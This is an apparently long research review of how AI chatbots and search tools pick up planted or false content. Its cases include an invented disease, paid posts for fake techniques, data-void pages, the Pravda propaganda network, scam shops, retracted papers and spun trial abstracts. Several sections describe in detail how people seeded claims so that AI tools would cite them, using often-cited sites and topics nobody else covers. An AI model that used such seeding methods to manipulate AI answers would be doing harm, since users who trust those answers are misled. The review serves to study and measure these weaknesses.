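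In May, Google revised its spam policy to state that attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search engine count as spam. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* described this as a clarification of existing rules. The policy's main penalty is to lower a site in the results or remove it, which makes sense for a spammer's own website but much less for a single comment on Reddit, because Google is very unlikely to remove Reddit. Google and OpenAI have deals to use Reddit's content, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026).

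ChatGPT's ordinary search now cites Reddit much less than it did. Reddit's share of its citations averaged 3.83% in the three weeks to August 7 and 0.52% from August 14 to 17, according to figures from the tracking company Promptwatch in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). The share also fell by 31% in Google's AI Mode and 11% in its AI Overviews. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company was responding to manipulation. OpenAI didn't answer a reporter's question about the change, and Promptwatch can't rule out a fault in its own data. A similar fall in September 2025 may have happened because Google stopped returning 100 results at a time, according to Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained*.

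On August 8, the share of ChatGPT's background searches limited to a single website also rose from 0.37% to 16.8% in a day. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a query after the change in which ChatGPT searched one Reddit community by name, going back ten years, and took six of its eight citations from it.

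## An invented disease and the warnings its papers carried

The papers that introduced bixonimania, an invented eye condition, stated plainly that the work was made up, but chatbots still described the disease as real. The sentences that the Cornell Tech team added to Reddit threads gave no sign that they were fake.

### How bixonimania spread

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. In early 2024, her team invented a disease that supposedly caused sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time. They described it in two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, which hosts work that hasn't been peer-reviewed. *Nature* reported on the case in April 2026, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether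 A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarizes that report.

The team made the fakery obvious. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and neither his university nor its city exists. The methods section included the sentence "This entire paper is made up" and described the 50 participants as invented. Osmanovic Thunström recalled in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the team thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab and credited the Sideshow Bob Foundation with funding.

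In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discolored eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

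The hoax also fooled three human researchers at the Maharishi Markandeshwar Institute of Medical Sciences and Research in India, who cited the preprints as real sources in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal, according to Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026). Their paper described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the paper after the hoax came to light, and the preprint server took down both preprints.

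Osmanovic Thunström believes the *Cureus* paper made chatbots treat the disease as more credible, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but she gave no comparison of their answers before and after the paper came out.

### Training or live search?

A chatbot can repeat a false claim that it absorbed in training or found in a live search. Osmanovic Thunström had training in mind and expected her pages to end up in Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web that AI companies use as training data. She invented a university because she thought university sources would count for more.

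The timing suggests that the earliest answers came from web search. She noticed "immediately" that chatbots had picked up the posts and preprints, while companies usually need months to train and release a model on new web pages. Copilot was also part of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The answers people got in 2025 are harder to explain, because by then a model could have learned about bixonimania in training, looked it up, or both.

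Asking one model the same questions with search on and off would have helped to settle this, but neither published account describes such a test. Neither gives the number of questions the team asked, so the case shows that chatbots could be fooled but not how often. The team tested ordinary chatbots, not deep-research tools.

The remedy depends on where the error came from. If a chatbot finds the preprint by searching, it can at least read the disclaimer, and taking the page down should eventually change the answer. If the model learned the claim in training, taking the page down won't change the answer until the company trains a new model.

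A later test shows that a chatbot can pick up invented claims through search alone. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) paid a marketing company $14 to promote PedoSAT, an imaging technique they had made up. The company published 13 posts within 28 minutes. An hour later, too soon for the model to have been retrained, the Chinese chatbot Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated invented details that no chatbot had mentioned before the purchase.

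### A warning on the same page as the claim

"This entire paper is made up" is second-order information: it removes the paper's support for its claim without showing that the claim is false. Someone who discards one bad trial of magnesium can still look at the other trials. The only other sources on bixonimania were two blog posts by the same team and, later, a paper that relied on the preprints. Anyone who took the disclaimer seriously would have had no reason to think the disease existed.

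The chatbots may never have received the warning. A search often returns only a short passage, and a passage about symptoms wouldn't include a sentence from the methods section. The jokes and disclaimers that Osmanovic Thunström described were in the preprints, so a chatbot that found only the blog posts may have received fewer signs of fakery. The *Cureus* paper repeated the claim without the warning. A chatbot could also have received the disclaimer and failed to apply it, which would be a more serious fault. Telling these possibilities apart would require records of what each chatbot retrieved.

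The three researchers who cited the preprints had fewer excuses, since they could have read the papers. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that people increasingly use AI to find references without looking at the sources.

### Retracted papers

Few genuine papers contain a confession, but thousands have a retraction notice, which also warns readers not to rely on the paper. A person who opens a retracted paper is unlikely to miss it. Librarians who looked up a retracted article from *Breast Cancer Research* found a bold red banner on the publisher's site and a large red warning on PubMed, the main index of medical research, according to MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*. A model that relies on its memory, or on an abstract that a database copied years ago, may miss both warnings.

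Models' memory is a poor guide to whether a paper has been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The papers had received a lot of public attention, and all had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models answered that the paper had not been retracted. When they did recognize a retraction, they usually got the details wrong.

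Thelwall also tested the models on about 34,000 articles that he believed to be sound, and they very rarely called one retracted. The set accidentally included three retracted papers with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full texts, the models identified the retraction in eight of nine checks. In the ninth, DeepSeek R1 answered that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction.

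So the models could mostly use a warning they were shown, even though they rarely recalled one from memory. But three papers are a very small sample, and the conditions were ideal, since the warning was the first word of the title and the question was about nothing else.

Models also can't make up for a missing notice by judging the paper themselves. When Thelwall asked Gemma 3 whether articles contained clear errors in their methods, it answered yes for almost every article in all eight journals he tested, so its answers don't help identify the papers that deserve retraction.

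A model also tends not to mention a retraction unless asked. In an earlier study, Thelwall and others had ChatGPT-4o-mini assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or any other concern about reliability, according to *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do scientific research. The magazine Horizons reported that ChatGPT rated 190 of the papers as world-leading, internationally excellent or close to it. Journals had retracted 173 of the 217 papers, so more than 5,000 of the assessments covered a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction.

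### Do search and specialist tools do better?

Web search should help, because it gives a model access to current notices. In the summer of 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). For each paper, they asked every tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the paper, and say whether it had been retracted and why.

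ChatGPT 5 did best, handling all five requests correctly for eight of the 15 papers. The six general-purpose tools each did this for between four and eight papers, while SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are sold specifically for research, did it for none. The team suspects that some of these tools search databases that aren't updated often enough to include new retractions.

A tool failed on a paper if any of its five answers was wrong, and calling a paper "heavily criticized" without stating that it was retracted counted as wrong. Asking for overviews and lists is closer to delegating research, since a person new to a topic has no particular paper to ask about. In those responses, the number of retracted papers that a tool included without a warning ranged from two of 15 for Microsoft Copilot to eight for SciSpace.

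*MIT Technology Review* got similar results in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus used 18 of them in its answers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without noting a retraction, according to an extract on the research blog beSpacific. Some of the companies have since tried to fix the problem.

Yao and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 53 times, and DeepSeek once. But ChatGPT was also the best at working out which paper the question was about, so DeepSeek's low count may reflect a failure to find the retracted papers rather than care in avoiding them.

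The most encouraging result for deep-research tools comes from Tay's blog post *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. Tay turned the title of a retracted 2020 paper about mentoring young scientists into a question. The deep-research tools from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity flagged that the paper had been retracted. Several academic tools, including SciSpace, scite's assistant and Undermind, summarized it without mentioning the retraction.

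Tay chose a well-publicized retraction, which probably made the task easier for tools that search the whole web, because they could find news stories and blog posts about it. An academic database may contain only the abstract. A less publicized retraction would be a harder test.

*Dead Science Walking* proposes a way to score reports on this:

*R* = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) ÷ (all citations used as support)

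If a report uses 40 citations as support and two of them are retracted papers cited without a warning, it scores 1 − 2/40, or 0.95. Retractions are so rare that a typical report would score about 0.998 without any effort to avoid them, so the score is useful mainly on topics with many retracted papers. It also counts every citation equally, so a report whose main conclusion depended on one retracted trial would still score 0.975 if its other 39 citations were sound. A better score would give more weight to the citations that the conclusion depends on.

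### Data voids

Bixonimania was an extreme example of a data void, because before 2024 a search for the word would have found nothing. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described in 2019 how people exploit such gaps in ordinary search engines. Propagandists can coin a new term, revive an old one that reliable writers have abandoned, or reword a familiar idea so searches lead to different pages. They can also publish false claims about breaking news before reporters have the facts, or answer conspiracy-minded questions that no reliable site has addressed. Then they encourage people to search for themselves.

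Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested how easily this works on chatbots in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 harmless claims, including one about the 2026 Singapore Airshow that small aircraft are always red. They published one web page for each claim, waited 25 days, and then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims in neutral, excited and skeptical tones. Of the 504 answers, 31% cited the planted page, used its content or listed it as a source.

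The choice of website made the biggest difference. The chatbots picked up the page in 56% of answers when it was on an established site more than six years old, in 29% when it was on a new site that the team had submitted to Google, and in none when it was on a new site that search engines were left to discover. Features meant to make AI tools more likely to use a page, such as statistics and a summary near the top, had no detectable effect.

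Of the chatbot answers that cited or used a planted page, 27% included a warning, for instance that the claim was unverified. The rest, about 22% of all 504 answers, repeated or cited an invented claim without a warning.

Skeptical questions didn't reliably keep the planted pages out of ChatGPT's answers, but they drew more warnings. Among answers that used the planted pages, ChatGPT included a warning in seven of 13 when the question was skeptical and three of 14 when it was neutral. A user who already has doubts is therefore more likely to be warned than one who asks a neutral question.

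Every question in the study contained the invented term or claim, so the results apply to someone who has heard a rumor and asks about it. They don't show how often the same pages would turn up in answers to broader questions.

### The Cactus Gravity Protocol

Liu and colleagues tested both situations. In April 2026, they published articles about three topics on nine sites, including Medium, YouTube and several Chinese platforms, then questioned ten AI search tools every day for a week. They had recorded which sites the tools already cited most and chosen those.

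One topic was the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented technique that supposedly reduced bubble formation in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. Eight of the ten tools cited the articles within seven days. The eight included ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity, the four tools in the test that mainly serve English speakers.

The other two topics did much worse. Three of the ten tools cited a fake statistic that the team had added to the debate about whether AI will replace junior programmers. Three tools also cited articles about an invented ergonomic keyboard.

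A tool can cite an article without accepting its claims. Once Grok had begun citing the protocol, it repeated the articles' distinctive details in 53% of its answers. Perplexity cited the articles in 37% of its answers but, by the team's count, never repeated a detail. That count is a little odd, because the team's list of details includes the protocol's name, which an answer about the protocol would almost have to mention. The team also didn't record whether answers endorsed or questioned the protocol.

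A BBC reporter had already done something similar with an invented hot-dog-eating title. The reporter got ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools to tell users that the reporter was "really, really good at eating hot dogs", in the reporter's words, which a reader quoted below a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier. Schneier (2026) titled the post *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but tools that search the web could have picked up the claim without being trained on it.

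### Why some planted claims succeed and others fail

Competition from other pages probably explains a lot. Presumably almost nobody else had written about the reporter's hot-dog eating, and nobody had written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol. A great deal has been written about the future of junior programmers, so a single fake statistic had to compete with many other sources. The bixonimania conversations also fit this pattern, since the chatbot went through real eye conditions before suggesting the invented one.

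The keyboard is a less obvious case because it was as fictitious as the protocol. But the team asked about it as a shopper would, requesting comparisons and buying advice, so the answers could feature real keyboards instead. Liu and colleagues note that the topics differed in several ways at once, so their experiment can't isolate the cause.

A follow-up suggests that invented products and businesses aren't especially hard to promote. The team made up ten more topics, including a bookstore, a toy and a late-night soymilk stall, and published three posts about each. Nine of the ten were picked up by at least one tool. The exception was an aroma storage box, whose name the tools apparently misread.

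The choice of site mattered here as well. For five obscure travel destinations, the team published one article on a site the tools often cited and a matching article on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always appeared in answers first. The best of the other sites needed 20 posts before any tool cited it, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog went uncited for a week. A forger therefore gains more from one post on an often-cited site than from dozens elsewhere, and popular Reddit threads were attractive targets for the same reason.

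Some tools were less susceptible than others, but it is hard to know why. DeepSeek never cited the protocol or any of the ten later topics. It may have filtered out the posts as unreliable, or its search may not have found them.

Deleting the false pages helped only gradually. Liu and colleagues took down their articles on the eleventh day, but Doubao was still citing the protocol four days later. The chatbot was probably using stored copies, which would also explain how a research tool can keep relying on a paper after its retraction.

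None of these experiments shows how much an explicit disclaimer helps. To find out, researchers would have to publish the same invented claim with and without a disclaimer like the one in the bixonimania preprints, then compare the chatbots' answers. If the disclaimer made little difference, they would need to check whether the chatbots had received it at all.

When a planted claim has no disclaimer, a tool could at least tell the user how little evidence supports it. If screens gave large numbers of people pink eyelids, eye doctors would have written about it, so finding only two recent preprints should have counted against the disease. Guerra and colleagues suggest flagging claims with thin support, but warn against dismissing every claim with few sources. A real but rare disease also has only one source when it is first reported.

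## State propaganda: chatbots compared with search engines

Most of the experiments so far measured how often AI tools repeated something false, but not how often people would have found the same falsehood by searching the web themselves. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR published a test that made this comparison using false stories that had recently circulated on the real web, and the chatbots did better than the search engines.

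### Thirty questions about 15 false stories

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or aligned groups had spread since December 2025, along with its fact-check of each. The researchers wrote two questions per narrative, one asking neutrally whether something had happened and a second assuming that it had. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine in June, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the second question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

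In mid-July, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all of which could search the web. NPR entered the same questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and collected the first page of links from each. It also analyzed any AI summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. The test covered ordinary chatbots, not deep-research tools.

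NPR checked whether each AI answer began by correcting the false claim, analyzed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunking, one that did none was a complete failure, and the rest were "muddled". A page of search links failed if the only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically.

The chatbots debunked the false stories roughly three-quarters of the time, and all six rejected the claim about the monastery. They left the falsehood entirely unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers (6.7%), according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The search engines did so on 18 of 120 pages (15%).

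The AI summaries above search results debunked most of the false stories, but they did worse than either the chatbots or the links below them. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk the story. DuckDuckGo's summaries fell between the two. Someone who reads only Bing's summary may therefore be worse off than someone who scrolls past it to the links. NPR sent Microsoft questions that the summaries had failed, and Microsoft has since stopped showing summaries for them.

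### How fair was the comparison?

The chatbots do better than search only when complete failures alone are counted. If muddled answers also counted as failures, the chatbots would fail about 25% of the time, compared with roughly 15% for search. But that would hold the chatbots to a much stricter standard than search. A page of search results passed if it had one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood, even if all the others did, and that link could be a background article that never mentioned the claim.

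Still, some muddled answers could easily mislead people. When asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed it to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The real source was a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI said it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but may not help much if readers have to scroll through repeated disinformation to reach them.

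The search engines may also have had a disadvantage. A person using Google might type "Kyiv monastery attack" instead of asking why Ukraine bombed the monastery, and get better results. The search total also includes Yandex. If Yandex produced ten of the 18 failures, the other three engines would have failed on 8 of 90 pages, or 9%, which is not far from the chatbots' rate.

The sample is also small. Chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time if all 300 results were independent, but they may not be. The questions covered just 15 stories, and a story with little accurate coverage could cause several tools to fail at once. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use, and that many of the failed responses contained useful context and links.

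NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* notes that the company licenses data about false claims to technology companies, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasize chatbots' failures. Its involvement is less worrying here because this result was mostly favorable to chatbots and NPR did the scoring.

### What the chatbots did with their sources

The chatbots probably did better because of how they used their sources, not because they found better ones. NPR checked the cited pages against databases of state-controlled and state-aligned media and found that AI answers mostly cited such sites about as often as the search engines listed them.

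In one case, the researchers asked how many people had signed an online petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president. ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. A user given only a list of links would have to work this out alone. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that chatbots can also find evidence in other languages. He had seen one find the only existing debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish.

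Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned outlets more often than its successful ones did. Those outlets may have misled Claude, or they may be more common in search results on topics where accurate reporting is hard to find.

The test was also only in English. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government and leaders more favorably when researchers asked in Chinese. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom, so people there may get less help from a chatbot than NPR's results suggest.

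### The Pravda network

Before this test, many researchers expected chatbots to be unusually vulnerable to propaganda. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian material in several languages. The network, now usually called Pravda, published more than 3.6 million articles that year. Investigators suspected it was aimed at AI systems more than human readers, a tactic they called "LLM grooming".

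*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes one response, which was to filter Pravda sites out of a multilingual model's training data. That should keep the articles out of the model's memory, but it won't stop a chatbot built on the model from finding them in a live search.

NewsGuard's audits made the threat of state propaganda in chatbots look serious. In June 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with 57 prompts, and they repeated Russian disinformation 32% of the time and often cited fake local news sites, according to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024). In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers.

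A broader NewsGuard audit in August 2025 found that chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. But beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* also reports that they went from declining 31% of questions to declining none. If all the remaining answers debunked the claims, debunkings also rose, from 51% to 65%. Whether this change left users better off depends on what they used to do after a refusal. Those who gave up were not misled, but any who turned to a search engine may have found the same falsehood there.

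The rates also varied widely between chatbots. Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, Gemini in about 17%, ChatGPT in 40% and Perplexity in 47%, according to The Decoder.

*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports the results of NewsGuard's August 2026 audit, which tested chatbots on claims favorable to China. Ten Western chatbots failed to debunk the claims 24% of the time, and seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time. The Chinese chatbots did worse mainly because they often declined to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive. The Western figure is close to the one from NPR's test, in which about a quarter of the answers fell short of a debunking. The 24% shouldn't be read as an improvement on the 35% from 2025, because the claims were different and the newer figure counts refusals as failures.

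### Deliberate seeding or scarce alternatives?

A chatbot may cite a Pravda site because the network's tactics worked or because no other site covered the subject. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, set out to compare these explanations. In April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support the false claim.

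Fourteen of the Pravda citations came from questions in NewsGuard's own report, and 20 came from very specific questions the team had modelled on Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. None came from the three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The team concluded that chatbots cite these sites mainly when they reach a data void, and that NewsGuard had exaggerated the danger by using obscure prompts. They also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its scoring method, and for including in its count some answers that had flagged a claim as false.

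The evidence for data voids is weaker than the study suggests. The researchers chose the specific questions because only Pravda had covered those stories, so a search was always likely to return Pravda's pages. They also tested for grooming mainly by checking citations, which can't show whether a model absorbed a claim in training. Gemini never cited a Pravda site, but it gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. It isn't clear that Pravda's pages caused those errors, whether by filling a data void or otherwise.

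The two explanations are also compatible. In *Talking points*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) describes LLM grooming as an attempt to target data voids. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda does this deliberately, because it mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not other outlets have covered the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids even if it doesn't target them.

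In NPR's later test, chatbots mostly didn't cite state-aligned media more than search engines did, which gives some support to the skeptics. If Pravda and similar sites had found a way to reach AI systems in particular, chatbots should have cited such media more. The result doesn't rule out an effect through training, but it suggests that propaganda in live search results is as much a problem for search engines as for chatbots.

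### Shopping for shoes and finding a scam

Chatbots look less reliable when people ask them where to shop. In September 2026, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad, and what their regional websites were. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. When a risky site appeared, the chatbots recommended it 57% of the time, listed it without comment 34% of the time, and warned against it 9% of the time.

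Podqi sells software that finds counterfeit goods and fake shops for brands and helps remove them, so alarming results are good for its business. Its definition of a risky site was also broad. According to a Russian-language report, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026), Podqi included abandoned web addresses, which scammers might take over later, and counted answers that warned the user. Risky sites appeared in about 9% of all 6,795 answers, and the chatbots actively recommended one in roughly 5%.

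In one case, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its products were authentic. Risky addresses appeared most often in answers about international shipping and regional sites (16%), partly because the chatbots sometimes invented regional stores. The risk was about twice as high for smaller brands as for well-known ones. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month, so the figures may already be out of date.

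The security company Netcraft found a lower rate when it asked four AI tools for the login pages of large banks and retailers, with malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 answers (*Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*). Famous companies' login pages are presumably easier to identify than a small brand's regional shop.

### Do published debunkings make the difference?

The chatbots may have handled propaganda better because somebody had already debunked it. NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every story in NPR's test, and reporters had covered many of the events. By contrast, a fake shop may be only days old, and few people write articles about individual scam sites. Neither NPR nor Podqi tested this explanation.

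Wack and other researchers tested part of this explanation using false narratives with little credible coverage. Abu-Fadel reports that models rejected 93% of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. The difference fits the explanation, but fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which may be easier to identify as false for other reasons. Published debunkings also can't account for all of the models' success, since the models rejected most of the narratives that no certified fact-checker had addressed.

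Fake shops can benefit from missing information. In a June 2026 case, ChatGPT recommended some convincing copies of Russell & Bromley's website, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores*. Scammers had built the copies after Russell & Bromley stopped trading as an independent retailer, which left them with less competition from the original shop.

The form of the question may matter just as much. A user who asks why Ukraine bombed a monastery gives the chatbot a claim it can look up and reject. Asking where to buy Stüssy clothes doesn't mention any site, so the chatbot has to check the shops it finds without being asked. The models in the MisKnow-Agent experiment likewise accepted claims that they rejected when asked directly. Researchers could test this by asking chatbots both where to buy a brand and whether a specific fake site is genuine.

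### What would the user have done instead?

The chatbots' error rate of 6.7% looks better beside that of the search engines, which failed on 15% of pages. Podqi's figures are harder to interpret because neither Landymore nor Antipov reports a comparison with ordinary search. If the same shopping questions brought up risky sites on 20% of Google's first pages, even Perplexity would be safer than Google, but if the figure were 1%, all three chatbots would be making shoppers less safe.

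The same problem affects studies of news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of answers about elections from four chatbots contained at least one factual error. That is a good reason for the companies to improve their products, but a voter choosing between a chatbot and a search engine also needs to know how many errors are in the articles she would otherwise read, and whether she would notice them.

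Even NPR's comparison covers only part of this, because it scored pages of links, not the beliefs of people who had read them. Someone might click the one false link on a page that passed, or recognize propaganda on a page that failed. Searching online to evaluate misinformation can also make it seem more believable, as Aslett and others found in a 2024 *Nature* paper cited by Alyukov and colleagues.

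A better test would give people and AI tools the same questions and compare their final answers. The Synthetic Web experiment came close to this, and people did far better than the models. But the participants knew that they were in a study and that some articles might be false, so they may have been more careful than someone who looks up a news story on her phone and reads only two headlines.

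## Misleading commentary: slanted abstracts, neutral tone and hedged claims

A chatbot can reject a false story about a bombed monastery if someone has published the facts. A page that misleadingly interprets accurate facts is harder to resist. Medical papers are the best-studied example. Researchers call writing *spin* when it makes a trial look more favorable to a treatment than the data justify.

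The usual definition of spin comes from Isabelle Boutron and others, and *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* repeats it. Spin is reporting that highlights a treatment's benefit even though the main result wasn't statistically significant, or that distracts readers from that result, whatever the writer's motive. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues, 2012) also counts unintentional spin.

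### A failed trial with a cheerful abstract

Suppose researchers give magnesium to 200 poor sleepers and a placebo to 200 others. Their main outcome, chosen in advance, is how long people take to fall asleep after eight weeks of treatment. The magnesium group averages 31 minutes and the placebo group 33, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers then repeat the comparison in ten subgroups and find that women over 65 fell asleep 12 minutes sooner on magnesium (p = 0.03). They conclude in the abstract that magnesium significantly shortened the time to sleep in older women, and that this supports its use for insomnia.

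The numbers are all correct. But if magnesium does nothing and the ten comparisons are independent, each has a 5% chance of looking significant, so there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one will. The result in older women might justify another trial, but this trial gives little reason to take magnesium. A deep-research report that repeated the researchers' conclusion would still pass a check that its citations support its claims, because the abstract contains that conclusion.

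Spin like this is common. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) reports that manual audits found it in 47% to 71% of abstracts for trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (June 2026) found a lower rate of 35%, or 25 of 71 trials. The most common form was optimistic language, such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging". Reports of six trials emphasized a subgroup.

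### How language models read spun abstracts

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether spin misleads language models. It used 30 spun abstracts from cancer trials that had missed all their main outcomes, plus versions that Boutron's team had rewritten to remove the spin. One abstract concluded that a breast cancer drug was "at least as effective" as its comparator, which Boutron's team changed to "was not more effective". The team had also replaced drug names with labels such as "treatment A", so that readers couldn't rely on what they already knew.

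The researchers asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely each treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated the spun versions 3.38 points higher. When Boutron's team asked human experts the same question, the difference was 0.71 points. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 1.35 for the human figure, all of it far below the models' average. The experts also rated the spun trials as less rigorous, which suggests some of them noticed a problem.

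Wording doesn't explain the whole difference. In the breast cancer example, the rewriters also added results missing from the original abstract, including the death rate in each group, and removed some favorable-looking figures. But the models seem to rely heavily on whatever conclusion they are given. GPT-4o Mini gave one cervical screening method a 7 after reading the spun abstract and a 3 after reading the neutral one.

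When asked to identify spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But even models that scored above 80% were more easily swayed by it than the experts were. The MisKnow-Agent experiment found a similar gap between detecting a falsehood and resisting it.

Spin also remained when the models rewrote the abstracts in plain language for a fifth-grader. Three models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone, and their ratings were 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. No people rated the summaries, so the effect on patients is unknown.

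Telling the models whether an abstract contained spin reduced the average difference from 3.38 points to 1.94. Having them decide this for themselves just before rating the treatment reduced it to 1.14, but that prompt also told them to be more skeptical of abstracts with spin, so it partly instructed them to lower their scores. Yun and colleagues repeated the tests on 150 abstracts from other areas of medicine, using GPT-4o to write the neutral versions. The initial difference was smaller, at 1.99 points, and giving models their own earlier verdict about spin didn't reduce it.

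All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier. A later study suggests that a more precise question can also protect a model from spin. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) asked OpenAI's o1 whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its main outcome. o1 was right 92% of the time when it saw only the abstract's conclusions and 97% when it saw the title and full abstract.

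In ten cases, o1 judged a failed trial a success when given only the conclusions, but judged it correctly when given the full abstract. Six of those conclusions omitted the main outcome, one stressed a subgroup, and one mixed up main and secondary outcomes. In the other two cases, o1 misread the control treatment as the new one, so those errors are not a sign of spin.

Asking a model whether a trial met its main outcome directs it to one result. Yun and colleagues asked for an overall impression of the treatment, which leaves more room for the trial authors' framing to influence the answer. Someone who asks a research tool whether magnesium helps with sleep is also asking for an overall impression.

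### Overstatement that the model adds

A model can also add exaggeration of its own. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. The study looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping a quantity, so that a finding about some patients becomes one about patients in general; changing the past tense to the present, as when "magnesium shortened" becomes "magnesium shortens"; and turning a finding into a recommendation.

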